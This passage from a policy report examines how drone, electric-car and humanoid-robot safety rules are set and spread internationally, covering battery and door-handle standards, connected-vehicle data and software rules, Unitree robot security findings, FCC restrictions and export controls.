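Rescue teams use drones with thermal cameras to find missing people in the dark, and farmers use drones to spray crops. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that sheriffs as well as farmers objected, and that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, wouldn't fully endorse the ban. People who write to a regulator are seldom a fair sample, but these objectors included public agencies that the government might have expected to support a security measure.

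Such users don't always win. In April 2023 Florida barred its public agencies from flying drones from makers not on a state-approved list, and police and fire departments had to ground DJI drones they had already bought. Federal policy has been harder on new models than on machines already in use. DJI's large market share probably hurt the company, because the more police forces relied on its drones, the more that reliance looked like a security risk.

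### Which robot defaults would last

Liu calls the danger in such cases governance lag, the widening gap between how fast companies deploy embodied AI and how fast public institutions can observe, understand and respond to it. He builds on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once it is established. His examples are mostly about work and wages, but he expects the lag to affect safety too.

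The history of drones supports him on the delay, but only for the rule that affected how the machines worked. The FAA required owners to register their drones less than eleven months after the White House crash. It took more than eight and a half years to require drones in flight to identify themselves.

Drones fit the Collingridge dilemma less well. Most consumer drones had geofencing for over a decade, which should have made it hard to remove, yet DJI removed it with little effort. Liu notes that improvements can spread by software update faster than institutions can adjust. The removal of a safety function can spread just as fast.

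An update to a humanoid could change how fast it walks near people, which areas it avoids, which requests it refuses and whose orders it takes. The maker could remove any of these limits as easily as DJI removed its no-fly zones, unless a law or contract prevented it. Makers are most likely to remove the limits that slow down a customer's work. If a warehouse robot slows to half a metre per second whenever someone walks past, its operator will eventually ask for a way to turn that off.

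A default can last without a law if it also benefits the owner. DJI says it was the first to make drones fly home when they lose contact with the controller or run low on battery. This feature is also software, but DJI has had little reason to remove it, because owners want their drones back. Kneeling when the battery runs low protects an expensive humanoid as well as the person beside it, so makers will probably keep that behavior. They have less reason to keep a speed limit, because it mostly protects bystanders, who don't buy the robot.

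Hardware decisions, including mistakes, are the most likely to become fixed. A software update can't add a separate safety controller, touch sensors or enough reserve power for a robot to sit down safely. If a regulator wanted these after thousands of robots were in use, it would have to ban those robots, exempt them or accept an add-on, as the FAA did with broadcast modules for drones. An external safety computer like the one in the Siemens work cell could be the add-on for a robot that stays in one place, but not for one that moves around a hospital.

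China's identity codes for humanoids are the closest equivalent robots have to remote identification for drones. If the codes follow the same path as AeroScope, other countries might adopt the idea of a permanent code but choose their own format.

For now, too few humanoids are in use to push any regulator outside China into such a compromise. The FAA received about as many comments on its drone rule as there are humanoids in the world, and most of those humanoids are in China.

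## Whether home safety rules travel with exports: electric cars

DJI set its no-fly zones itself, and they applied abroad because it built them into every drone. A country's safety law normally doesn't apply to products sold abroad. Electric cars are the best test of whether it ever does, because China has strict safety standards for them and exports more of them than any other country.

### China's share of electric cars and batteries

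China made about 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars built in 2025 and exported more than 2.5 million, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Exports have grown quickly since. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) gives 4.61 million for the first ten months of 2026, counting plug-in hybrids, trucks and buses. The agency's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) finds that over a million cars that left China in the previous 18 months had not yet shown up as sales elsewhere.

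Cars made in China accounted for less than 20% of the EU's electric car sales in 2025, but 55% of sales outside China, Europe and the United States. Many countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa buy more than 80% of their electric cars from China. Chinese companies also supplied almost 75% of the batteries in the world's electric cars and over half of those in the EU, the IEA reports, but just over 5% in the United States.

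In most countries a carmaker can sell a model only after type approval, in which an authority has a sample tested and then accepts every identical car. The United States is the main exception, where makers certify their own cars. An exported car has to meet the rules of the country it goes to, so a Chinese rule travels with the car only if the car keeps a feature that China requires and the other country doesn't.

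### Two hours without a fire

China's 2020 standard allowed a battery pack to catch fire after one cell failed and set off the others, as long as at least five minutes had passed since the first failure. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), which replaced it, does not allow a fire at any point.

The testers make one cell fail, for example with a heating element, and watch the pack for two hours. Under the conditions listed in GMT8 Press' *The “Toughest Battery Safety Regulation in History” to Be Implemented*, nothing may burn or explode, and every monitored point must stay below 60°C. The system must also give a warning within five minutes, and no smoke may be visible in the cabin for five minutes after that. The old limit gave people time to get out of the car, while the two-hour requirement also protects the flats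 above an underground garage or the other cars on a ferry.

IGARR's *China* (2025) lists seven tests on single cells and 17 on whole packs or systems in China's new EV battery safety standard. In one new test, a steel ball 30 millimetres across hits the underside of the pack with 150 joules of energy, about that of a 15-kilogram weight dropped from a metre. Another new test short-circuits a battery after 300 fast charges, according to BEST Magazine's *China to implement new EV battery safety standard in 2026*.

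The standard took effect on 1 July 2026, and models that already had approval have until 1 July 2027 to comply (Ngo, 2025, *China mandates ‘No fire, no explosion’ safety rule for EV batteries*). *New Benchmark for EV Battery Safety* (i-HLS) reports that CATL, the largest battery maker, met the standard well before the start date. So the standard probably changed less at CATL than at its smaller rivals.

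It is unknown whether makers build exported cars to the standard. No known published test compares the same model bought in China and abroad. There is good reason to expect the same battery pack in both, because the pack sits in the floor of the car and affects its weight, stiffness and crash behavior. A second version would need its own engineering and approvals.

There are also reasons to doubt that the home rules will travel with exports. Barriers between cells cost money, and Chinese carmakers are in a price war. Packs that meet only the 2020 standard can stay in production for the home market until July 2027, and nothing in the standard stops a maker from exporting them after that. EU rules wouldn't stop them either, because UN Regulation 100, the battery rule that the EU applies, requires a warning at least five minutes before the cabin becomes dangerous but lets the pack burn afterwards.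 China has required export licences for battery-electric cars since January 2026, and could close the gap by refusing them to cars that fail the home standard.

The rule is even less likely to travel with Chinese batteries that go into other companies' cars. The two-hour result depends mostly on the barriers, vents and cooling around the cells, and a European carmaker that buys cells from CATL may design those parts itself. The cells would come with results from only seven of the rule's 24 tests.

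### Door handles that work without power

China's rule on door handles dealt with a foreign design. Tesla made flush, electrically operated handles its signature, and Chinese makers copied them to reduce drag and look modern, as Caixin's *China Bans Hidden Vehicle Door Handles in New Safety Standard* (2026) explains. Within a few years the design had become the norm in Chinese electric cars, though nobody had required it.

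When a crash cuts the car's 12-volt supply, the electric handles stop working, and rescuers may have nothing to pull. In October 2025 bystanders in Chengdu failed to open the doors of a burning Xiaomi car, and the driver died. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* reports that Chinese accidents caused by faulty door handles rose 47% in 2024 and that hidden handles accounted for 82% of them. It gives no totals, so the rise may represent a small number of accidents.

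China's door-handle standard applies from 1 January 2027. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release outside that works without tools after the airbags have gone off or the battery has caught fire. The outside handle must withstand a pull of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram object. Inside, each door needs a mechanical handle in plain view, on the door or within 300 millimetres of its edge, with a label readable in the dark. The doors must open mechanically in two tests, one on a parked car with the power cut and one after a crash. Models that already have approval get two more years, according to Oman Observer's *China to ban hidden car door handles, setting new safety standards* (2026).

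The industry ministry published the standard less than nine months after announcing the project. It consulted more than 40 companies, including Volkswagen's Chinese arm, so at least one foreign carmaker contributed to the text.

In August 2026 China's market regulator dealt with cars already on the road. *China is recalling millions of EVs* (Popa, 2026) puts the recall at over 4 million cars, nearly 2.98 million of them Teslas, and *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China’s Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) puts it at 4.2 million. The cars were recalled because people couldn't tell the emergency release inside from the trim around it. Most makers will add a warning label, and some will also send an update that lowers the windows after an impact, but neither fix changes the doors.

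Foreign carmakers are changing their doors, but the Chinese rule is only one possible cause. Tesla's design chief said in September 2025 that the company was working on combining the electronic and manual releases, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Is Redesigning Door Handles That Drew Safety Scrutiny* (2025). That was four months after China announced its project, but Tesla was also under scrutiny at home over trapped passengers. InsideEVs reports that Volvo is taking a similar approach and that Kia now makes the handles pop out on every EV6 when the doors unlock. Volvo belongs to the Chinese group Geely, so it is hardly an independent case. The InsideEVs writer complains that the handles on his own EV6 freeze in winter and are too difficult for passengers with arthritis, problems Kia could have learned about without a Chinese law.

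American law has not so far followed China's ban on hidden car door handles. WYSU's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) notes that the ban covers cars sold in China. The American car-safety regulator agreed in July 2026 to start considering a requirement for obvious mechanical releases, which could take years, according to Kovac's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026). In Europe, the crash-test program Euro NCAP addresses the same risk in its 2026 protocol, which is not law. Tesla builds the Model Y in Shanghai, Texas and Germany, and it would be clearer evidence that the rule has travelled if the Texan and German cars also got the outside mechanical release that Chinese law requires.

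If China's door-handle rule spreads abroad, China's production lead will have had little to do with it. The rule would spread through the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt a large market's rules worldwide, with China in place of the EU. Tesla has to comply because it sells cars in China, as any foreign company would in a large importing market. A door panel with room for a hand behind the handle also needs its own stamping tools, so a company with one global model has a reason to change the panel everywhere.

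China is also tightening control over car designs before they reach the road. In October 2026 the industry ministry said some makers had rushed out models without enough validation. It proposed that from 2027 makers submit more technical detail on innovative designs when they apply for approval, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026).

### The charging plug

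China issued its standard for charging plugs, GB/T 20234, in 2011. For safety, the plug locks into the car so that nobody can pull it out under high voltage, and the charger and car check the connection before the current flows. Every new electric car sold in China has the matching socket.

BYD, MG and Xpeng sell their cars in Europe with the European Combo 2 socket instead of the Chinese one. An EU directive from 2014 required public fast chargers to have a Combo 2 connector. It didn't require cars to have the matching socket, but a car that can't use the chargers is nearly impossible to sell. Tesla also varied its socket by region, using the Chinese one in China, Combo 2 in Europe and its own design in North America.

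Europe has its own carmakers, so countries that buy mostly Chinese cars are a better test. Imports from China met more than half of Southeast Asia's demand for electric cars in 2025, but Thailand's public fast chargers mainly use the Combo 2 plug, and Chinese makers fit it to the cars they sell there, as they do in Australia and Brazil. The Chinese plug has caught on in a few places, such as Uzbekistan, where Chinese cars arrived before much of a charging network existed.

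The international standard for fast-charging connectors, IEC 62196-3, also includes China's design, alongside the European, American and Japanese ones. However, most importing countries still use a different design from China's.

Exported electric cars did not keep the home market's plug because changing it was cheap and it had to fit charging stations already built abroad. A maker can swap the socket, a small part, on the assembly line, but the owner of a charging network would have to refit thousands of stations.

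### The vehicle forum in Geneva

Unlike robot makers, carmakers have a route for spreading rules: the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Despite "Europe" in the commission's name, any UN member can take part in the forum. The carmakers' international association and other industry and consumer groups attend without a vote.

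The forum administers two main treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including the EU's members, Japan, Britain and Australia, adopt UN Regulations and accept each other's approvals under them. A Chinese maker can therefore have its brakes approved in the Netherlands and use that approval in Japan. The 1998 agreement covers countries that don't accept foreign approvals, including China and the United States. Its members adopt global technical regulations by consensus, and members that vote for a regulation must start the process of bringing it into national law.

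Europe is well organized for this work. The Council of the EU settles a single position before each session, and its paper for June 2026 covered changes to nearly 100 existing regulations. China can vote only under the 1998 agreement, where it can block a text but can't pass one over another member's objection.

China has had some success in shaping international safety rules for electric cars. It sponsored the 2018 global regulation on electric vehicle safety with the EU, Japan and the United States. That regulation includes a five-minute warning, the same interval as in China's 2020 battery standard. If China gets its two-hour test into a later revision, the test could apply even in countries that buy no Chinese cars.

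Automated driving is the newer case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for systems that drive without a human. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for type approval. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires makers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document an argument that the system can do the whole driving task, and monitor the cars once they are in use.

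China's industry ministry says the country had a leading role in writing the global rules for self-driving cars, with its delegates serving as vice chair of the working party on automated vehicles and co-chair of the group that worked out the functional requirements (Wu, *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). Other countries held comparable posts. According to UNECE's session notes, a Japanese co-chair presented both drafts in March 2026. In November 2025, a French delegate speaking for the groups adapting older regulations warned that they might miss the June deadline (UNECE, *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, 2025).

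On 16 June, eight days before the vote, the Chinese ministry published a draft mandatory standard for automated driving. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the draft as aligned with the UN text. If so, Chinese driverless cars should need fewer changes for export. The draft's requirements will have spread further than those on batteries or doors, but China wrote them with other countries.

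### Robots without type approval

No country has a type-approval system for humanoids like the one for cars. Most makers can assess their own machines in the EU, the American authorization covers radio signals and national security, and China's mandatory standards are still proposals. Few foreign authorities would therefore make a Chinese maker change a robot's body. If Chinese law one day requires humanoids to have enough reserve power to sit down safely, exported versions would probably have it too, because changing the reserve for each market, like changing a car's battery pack, would be expensive.

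A maker could also leave the reserve out of the export model to save money, and people might not notice until there was an accident. With cars, an approval authority keeps a detailed record of what it approved, so an investigator can compare two versions of a model. For robots, any such record exists only in the maker's files.

China's door-handle rule affected Tesla because Tesla had sold millions of cars there. A Chinese rule for humanoid robots looks less likely to influence American makers, because none of them has a business in China on a similar scale, even though Chinese customers buy most of the world's humanoids. Chinese rules would mostly bind Chinese makers, so their effect abroad would depend on which safety features those makers keep in the robots they export.

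Robots may have to fit local connection standards, much as electric cars have to fit local charging plugs. Many European factories run driverless trucks through a common message format called VDA 5050, which German industry associations developed, and a humanoid that joins such a fleet may have to use it. The factory won't replace its control system for ten robots. Where a safety function depends on such a connection, as with an order to clear an aisle, the buyer's system will probably determine how it works, whoever built the robot.

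There is also no forum for robot safety rules whose votes oblige governments to act. ISO's standards are voluntary, and countries don't have to accept each other's robot certificates unless they share an arrangement such as the EU's single market.

WP.29 may eventually regulate some robots. Its expert groups had submitted 92 amendments to existing regulations by June 2026 to accommodate automated vehicles, and they named delivery robots as a use that may need its own vehicle category, according to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If that category were created, a wheeled robot delivering parcels along the street could need an approval that other countries accept, but a humanoid carrying a parcel upstairs to a flat would still come under the rules for machinery.

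## Who holds the data and controls the updates: connected cars and robots

A robot in a foreign warehouse keeps the joints and battery it was built with, but its software can change every month, and its sensors record the warehouse as it works. The buyer's safety therefore depends partly on who can update the software and who receives the recordings. Both problems arose first with connected cars, and China and the United States adopted different rules to address them.

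### What a networked robot records and sends

Unitree's G1 is the best-documented case because security researchers have examined its software and recorded its network traffic. It carries a depth camera, two microphones, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a satellite positioning receiver. Sensors in the joints measure position, torque and temperature, and an inertial sensor measures how far the body leans.

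Programs on the robot's own computer share these readings over an internal network. The balance software uses the joint readings and the robot's tilt, the mapping software builds a 3D model of the room, and the voice software processes sound. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a technical report on the G1, lists more than 40 of these data streams. The robot needs most of this data for only a moment and never has to send it elsewhere.

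A few of the robot's programs also connect to outside systems. One reports the robot's condition to a server, another fetches updates, and others handle conversation and stream camera video to a remote screen. The purpose of the data mostly determines what leaves the robot and who can see it.

| Purpose | Typical data | Where the data go | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Live images, speech, maps, joint readings | Nowhere, unless a model runs in the cloud | Owner, plus the model developer or cloud company |
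| Repair | Battery state, temperatures, faults, software versions | The maker's servers | Maker and its service partners |
| Training | Video matched to joint movements, with a note of whether the task succeeded | A data center | Whoever made the recording |

If a German warehouse runs a Unitree G1 under an American model in the cloud, the model's developer receives the pictures from the robot's cameras, because the model needs them to plan. Unitree receives reports on the robot's condition. The warehouse may have no copy of either, even though the pictures show its staff and stock. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data the product generates. It also allows the maker to use non-personal data only under a contract with that user.

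Governments can demand data too. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organizations to support intelligence work, and the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. The warehouse in this example deals with both a Chinese company and an American one, so either government could ask one of them for data.

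### Whoever signs the software

A maker that sends updates over the internet should sign each file. It calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with the corresponding public key and installs the file only if the signed fingerprint matches it. This proves who sent the file and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the new software is safe.

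Tesla has used software updates to change how its cars behave on the road. A 2020 release of an early version of its driver-assistance software let cars roll slowly through stop signs at quiet junctions. In early 2022, after discussions with the American car-safety regulator, Tesla removed the behavior from nearly 54,000 cars with another update, without any car having to visit a garage.

An update to a humanoid could even change limits that seem to be built into the hardware. Software in the drive electronics usually caps the current to each joint, so anyone who can rewrite that software can raise the cap as far as the motor allows. A separate safety controller is harder to alter, because engineers normally change its program through its own procedure, which leaves a record.

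UN Regulation 156, which also came from the vehicle forum in Geneva, requires carmakers to check before each software update whether it affects anything the approval authority checked and, if so, to return to the authority. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file updates with the ministry before sending them out.

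Robots have no equivalent. Most makers assess their own machines under the EU's Machinery Regulation, so their updates usually need no outside review before release. A buyer can refuse updates and run the robot offline, which preserves the behavior the buyer tested but also any security flaws discovered later.

### Chinese rules on car data

In March 2021 news agencies reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its compounds because of the cars' cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a Chinese government forum that the company would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. That summer five Chinese agencies issued trial rules on car data, which took effect in October.

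The provisions encourage carmakers to process data inside the car unless there is a real need to send it out, and to leave collection off until the driver turns it on. Data classed as "important" must stay in China unless the carmaker passes a government security assessment. This class covers traffic around military and government sites, personal information on more than 100,000 people, and video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, which a car with eight cameras can hardly avoid recording.

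Tesla said in May 2021 that it had set up a data center in China to store data from every car it sold on the mainland. In April 2024 the Chinese carmakers' association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built cars among those that had passed tests of data handling, such as whether a car hides the faces of people it films outside. It is clear who made China's data rule, and the rule affected Tesla, but there is no sign that it spread beyond China. A carmaker can easily add a separate data center for one country, much as it can fit a different charging socket.

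The data rule did affect the car's driving, though. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China wouldn't let Tesla take training video out of the country and that the American government wouldn't let it train its model in China. Tesla instead used simulation and internet videos of Chinese streets. When it released its city-driving features in China the following month, some owners reported fines because the car had used bus or bicycle lanes. Those reports don't prove that missing data caused the errors, but models typically learn about traffic lanes from local video. A robot model trained only on video from American hospitals could have similar trouble in a Chinese one.

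### American rules on car software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the American rule in January 2025, and it concerns code as well as data. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the rule on the grounds that Chinese and Russian companies may have to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. The rule covers the systems that let a car communicate with the outside, such as its cellular, Wi-Fi and satellite links, and the software that lets a highly automated car drive without a person.

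The rule bans software with a sufficient link to China or Russia from either system in new cars, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. BIS notes that manufacturers with such a link may not sell new cars containing these systems, even if they build the cars in the United States. The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds and, according to BIS, does not affect cars already on the road.

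Carmakers must show that they checked by sending BIS a declaration at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year that contains covered software (DLA Piper, 2026).

Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations* describes an exception that lets new cars use code developed before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to China or Russia modifies it after that date. An American carmaker can therefore keep using a Chinese supplier's old code but can't ask the supplier to fix it. This removes one route for sabotage but makes ordinary repairs harder. Car software is often specific to one model, and the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group that cites the Wall Street Journal, says that changing it on existing vehicles is risky.

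According to the same account, global suppliers are already moving software teams out of China because of the rule. The rule doesn't specify how a car should brake or steer, and drivers won't see any difference.

Carmakers outside China also had to ask for exceptions. In June 2026 Ford was seeking permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). Ford installs software in the car there (Bea, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, 2026). On 18 June BIS revised its narrow exception for limited uses of imported cars and created a registry of approved suppliers (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*).

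Congress may go further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes proposed legislation that would set ownership thresholds and could apply to carmakers headquartered outside China. By 4 December, lawmakers from both parties had agreed on a draft bill. In stages from January 2027, it would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

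### What a Unitree robot reports

The most detailed study of a humanoid's network traffic is *Cybersecurity AI* by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025). Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers examined the G1's firmware and, on 9 September 2025, recorded ten minutes of its outgoing messages on the robot itself, before they were encrypted.

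The robot was set to send a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The report gave the voltage and temperature of the battery cells, the state of charge, the tilt of the body, and the position, torque and temperature of the joints. It also listed which programs were running and how much memory they used. All of this was repair data, with no pictures or sound.

The robot connected within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after any interruption. Its settings held one server address for China and another for everywhere else. The researchers describe the servers that received the data as Chinese. They found no notice, consent request or way to opt out. They argue that this breaches European privacy law, though that is their own interpretation and not a regulator's finding.

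Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also call the G1 a trojan horse for surveillance, which goes further than their measurements. The robot's microphones and cameras feed internal data streams, and its software could send video to a cloud service. But the researchers write that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that any sound, video or maps left the robot.

In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, about 215 kilobytes in total. Ten minutes of speech at the quality of a mobile phone call takes about 900 kilobytes, and video from the G1's camera would take more than 100 megabytes. So the robot wasn't streaming speech or video to those two servers during the test. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* gives transmission rates that would add up to over 100 megabytes in ten minutes, but these probably describe short bursts, since the byte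 counts are about 500 times smaller.

Two or three status reports come to less than 14 kilobytes, and the researchers don't explain the rest of the 215. The byte counts also leave out conversations, which went over a separate connection. Ten minutes on one day can't show what the maker could request on another, especially since the program that fetches updates also receives commands.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that its robots are offline by default and connect only when a customer sets up and authorizes the connection. Once connected, the company said, a robot may send its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. It said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorization, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). By July 2026, when the FCC put foreign-made robots on its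 Covered List, Unitree was stressing that data from its American robots stay in the United States, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026).

The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest, since both describe a connected robot that reports its health to the maker. They differ on whether the customer knowingly agreed to this and on where the servers are. The location matters less than either side implies, because engineers in Hangzhou could read data on a server in Singapore or Virginia if Unitree gave them access.

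Later reports have overstated the finding. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) describes the allegation as regular transmission of audio, video and location, which the researchers had said they couldn't confirm.

Unitree has a worse record on an older machine. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that a service preinstalled on the Go1, a robot dog, let outsiders see where the robots were and view live video from any that were online. Unitree called this a vulnerability and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key to another company's cloud service, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company had stopped making the Go1 about two years earlier and said later robots don't use that service. But a robot dog can stay in use for years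 after production ends, and its owners depend on the maker to fix such flaws.

Unitree's handling of reported flaws is some evidence of how it would use its control over updates. Makris and Finisterre told the company in May 2025 about a flaw that could give an attacker full control of several of its robots, including the G1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree stopped answering in July and that the two researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. A year later, Humanoid Guide cites a report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch, and another researcher had disclosed new flaws in August 2026. Only Unitree could fix these flaws properly for every customer, and customers had no way to make it hurry.

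### Updates until January 2029

American security agencies relied on several of these episodes when they declared foreign-made robots a risk in July 2026. They warned of attacks that "manipulate the data and physical operation" of a robot (quoted in FCC, 2026). According to The Decoder, they also mentioned insecure updates and sensors that can map a building in detail. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that they cited the two Unitree cases and a flaw in early 2026 that exposed the cameras, microphones and floor plans of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

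These incidents are good evidence that makers secured their robots badly, but weaker evidence that makers or the Chinese government misused them. In each case, the danger that researchers demonstrated came from a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, and an American robot with the same flaw would be as dangerous.

The determination makes a stronger point when it notes that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. This probably refers to Chinese rules from 2021, which require makers to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days and restrict what anyone may publish before a fix exists. The ministry could then know about a flaw in a robot abroad while the robot's owner does not.

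Without a waiver, the listing would have stopped the maker from repairing such weaknesses in robots already on sale. FCC rules that took effect in December 2025 bar equipment on the Covered List from using the simplified procedure for changing a device after authorization, even for a security patch. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the agency therefore suspended this prohibition for software and firmware on the day of the listing. Robots that it had already authorized may receive updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029, including updates that keep the robot working, for example with a new operating system.

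A maker still can't change the hardware of an already authorized robot model without further permission, even if it discovers that the robot needs a stronger knee or a separate safety controller.

The waiver lets the companies that the determination describes as a risk keep control of updates. Without it, thousands of robots would have had known flaws that nobody could legally fix, which would probably have been worse. But the FCC's procedure deals with radio equipment, and minor changes generally need no filing, so an update that made a G1 walk twice as fast near people could go out without any official seeing it. The waiver requires that updates reduce harm to consumers, but the maker is the first to judge whether such an update does.

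Robots could not receive software updates after January 2029 if the FCC let the waiver lapse. In May 2026, the agency extended a similar waiver for foreign drones from January 2027 to 2029 (FCC, 2026).

The car rule controls updates more directly than the robot listing does. New cars may not contain software from companies linked to China, and old code loses its exemption if such a company edits it. The robot listing depends on where a company builds the machine and what share of the parts is American. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that the listing's definition of a robot mentions software and even the trained parameters of AI models, whether on board or remote, but the software's origin doesn't determine whether a robot counts as foreign. A humanoid assembled in an American factory from mostly American parts could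 therefore receive its updates from Hangzhou, China.

### Whether a large fleet produces a better model

Cheung's flywheel, in which working robots produce the data that improves them, depends on those robots sending back enough data. If they do, the company with the most robots might also end up with the best model. Robot makers would then replace the model developers in deciding which requests a robot refuses.

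A robot model learns from recordings that match what the robot saw with what its joints did. MERICS notes that such data are scarce compared with the text that trains language models, and hard to share because robots and their software differ so much. Companies collect the data in several ways, and robots sent to customers have so far not been the main source.

Many companies collect training data by paying people to steer robots through tasks, which is expensive because each hour of data takes at least an hour of paid work. AgiBot used about 100 robots to make AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings of 217 tasks. Models pretrained on it performed 30% better on average than models pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories. MERICS reports that China also has large state-backed centers that coordinate training data for start-ups in Beijing,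 Shanghai and Hefei.

A company can buy this kind of data without selling any robots. Generalist AI, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and human hands handling objects, and was adding 10,000 more each week.

Simulation is much cheaper than human demonstration. Nvidia said it produced 780,000 artificial recordings for its GR00T N1 model in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. By Nvidia's own measure, adding them to real data improved the model's performance by 40% over real data alone. Simulators model rigid bodies well, so Unitree can teach a robot to walk or dance in one. They model cloth, liquids and friction less well, and they include only the accidents that someone thought to add.

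Robots at customers' sites could produce more data than all of this. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would log 80,000 hours daily and pass Generalist AI's total in under four days. But each robot would have to record video, upload roughly a gigabyte an hour, and note whether it had succeeded, and its owner would have to agree. The G1's known status reports contain no images, so they can't be used to train a robot to load a dishwasher, and they total 1.3 megabytes a day, about as much as five seconds of video.

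The variety of training data may also matter more than its volume. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and tested the trained models more than 15,000 times on real robots. Performance in new places improved with the number of different environments and objects in the training data, but beyond a modest number, extra demonstrations in the same place added little. Using varied data that four people collected in one afternoon, a robot succeeded about 90% of the time at two simple tasks in new places.

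That result implies that the makers would gain a lot from a thousand robots in different homes but little from a thousand doing the same job on identical production lines. The Chinese government's program to place humanoids in factories, hospitals and shops could supply that variety, if the makers get to keep the recordings. But a rival with no fleet can also collect varied data by sending a few people with a robot to fifty kitchens.

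Cars offer the longest-running comparison. Tesla had built more than a million cars by 2020, and all the recent ones had cameras. Waymo, Google's sister company, had a few hundred when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that October. Tesla started its own service in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo's cars had lidar and detailed maps, so data weren't the only difference, but Tesla's much larger fleet clearly didn't put it ahead in driverless taxis. Fleet size doesn't seem to have been decisive for humanoids so far either, since Chinese companies build nearly all of them and MERICS still puts the United States ahead in robot models.

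A fleet's advantage is probably larger for safety than for skill. Demonstrators rarely record events such as a robot slipping on a wet floor near a child, and simulations include them only if an engineer anticipates them. But a robot that reports its status every 300 seconds would have about a 1 in 300 chance of catching a fall that lasts a second. For the maker to learn from falls, the robot would have to save data, including video, from the seconds before and after each one, and customers would have to share the moments they might least want the maker to see.

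## What import bans and export licences do to safety rules

A maker can learn from its robots' falls abroad only if it can sell robots there. Since 28 July 2026 the United States has refused to authorize new models of foreign-made humanoids. From 29 December China will require licences to export some legged robots, the strongest joints built for them, and the software and know-how for legged robots in general. Each government can now withhold something that robot companies elsewhere want. Either could use that power to demand safer robots, or the two industries could develop separately.

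### Hubs and who can close them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Banks, phone companies and manufacturers tend to connect to whichever hub most others already use, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

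One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012 an EU regulation made it disconnect Iranian banks. Three years later, under that and other sanctions, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, and SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in early 2016. Iran knew what it had to do to end the sanctions, and inspectors could check whether it had. A refusal without such a condition can still hurt its target but gives it no rule to follow.

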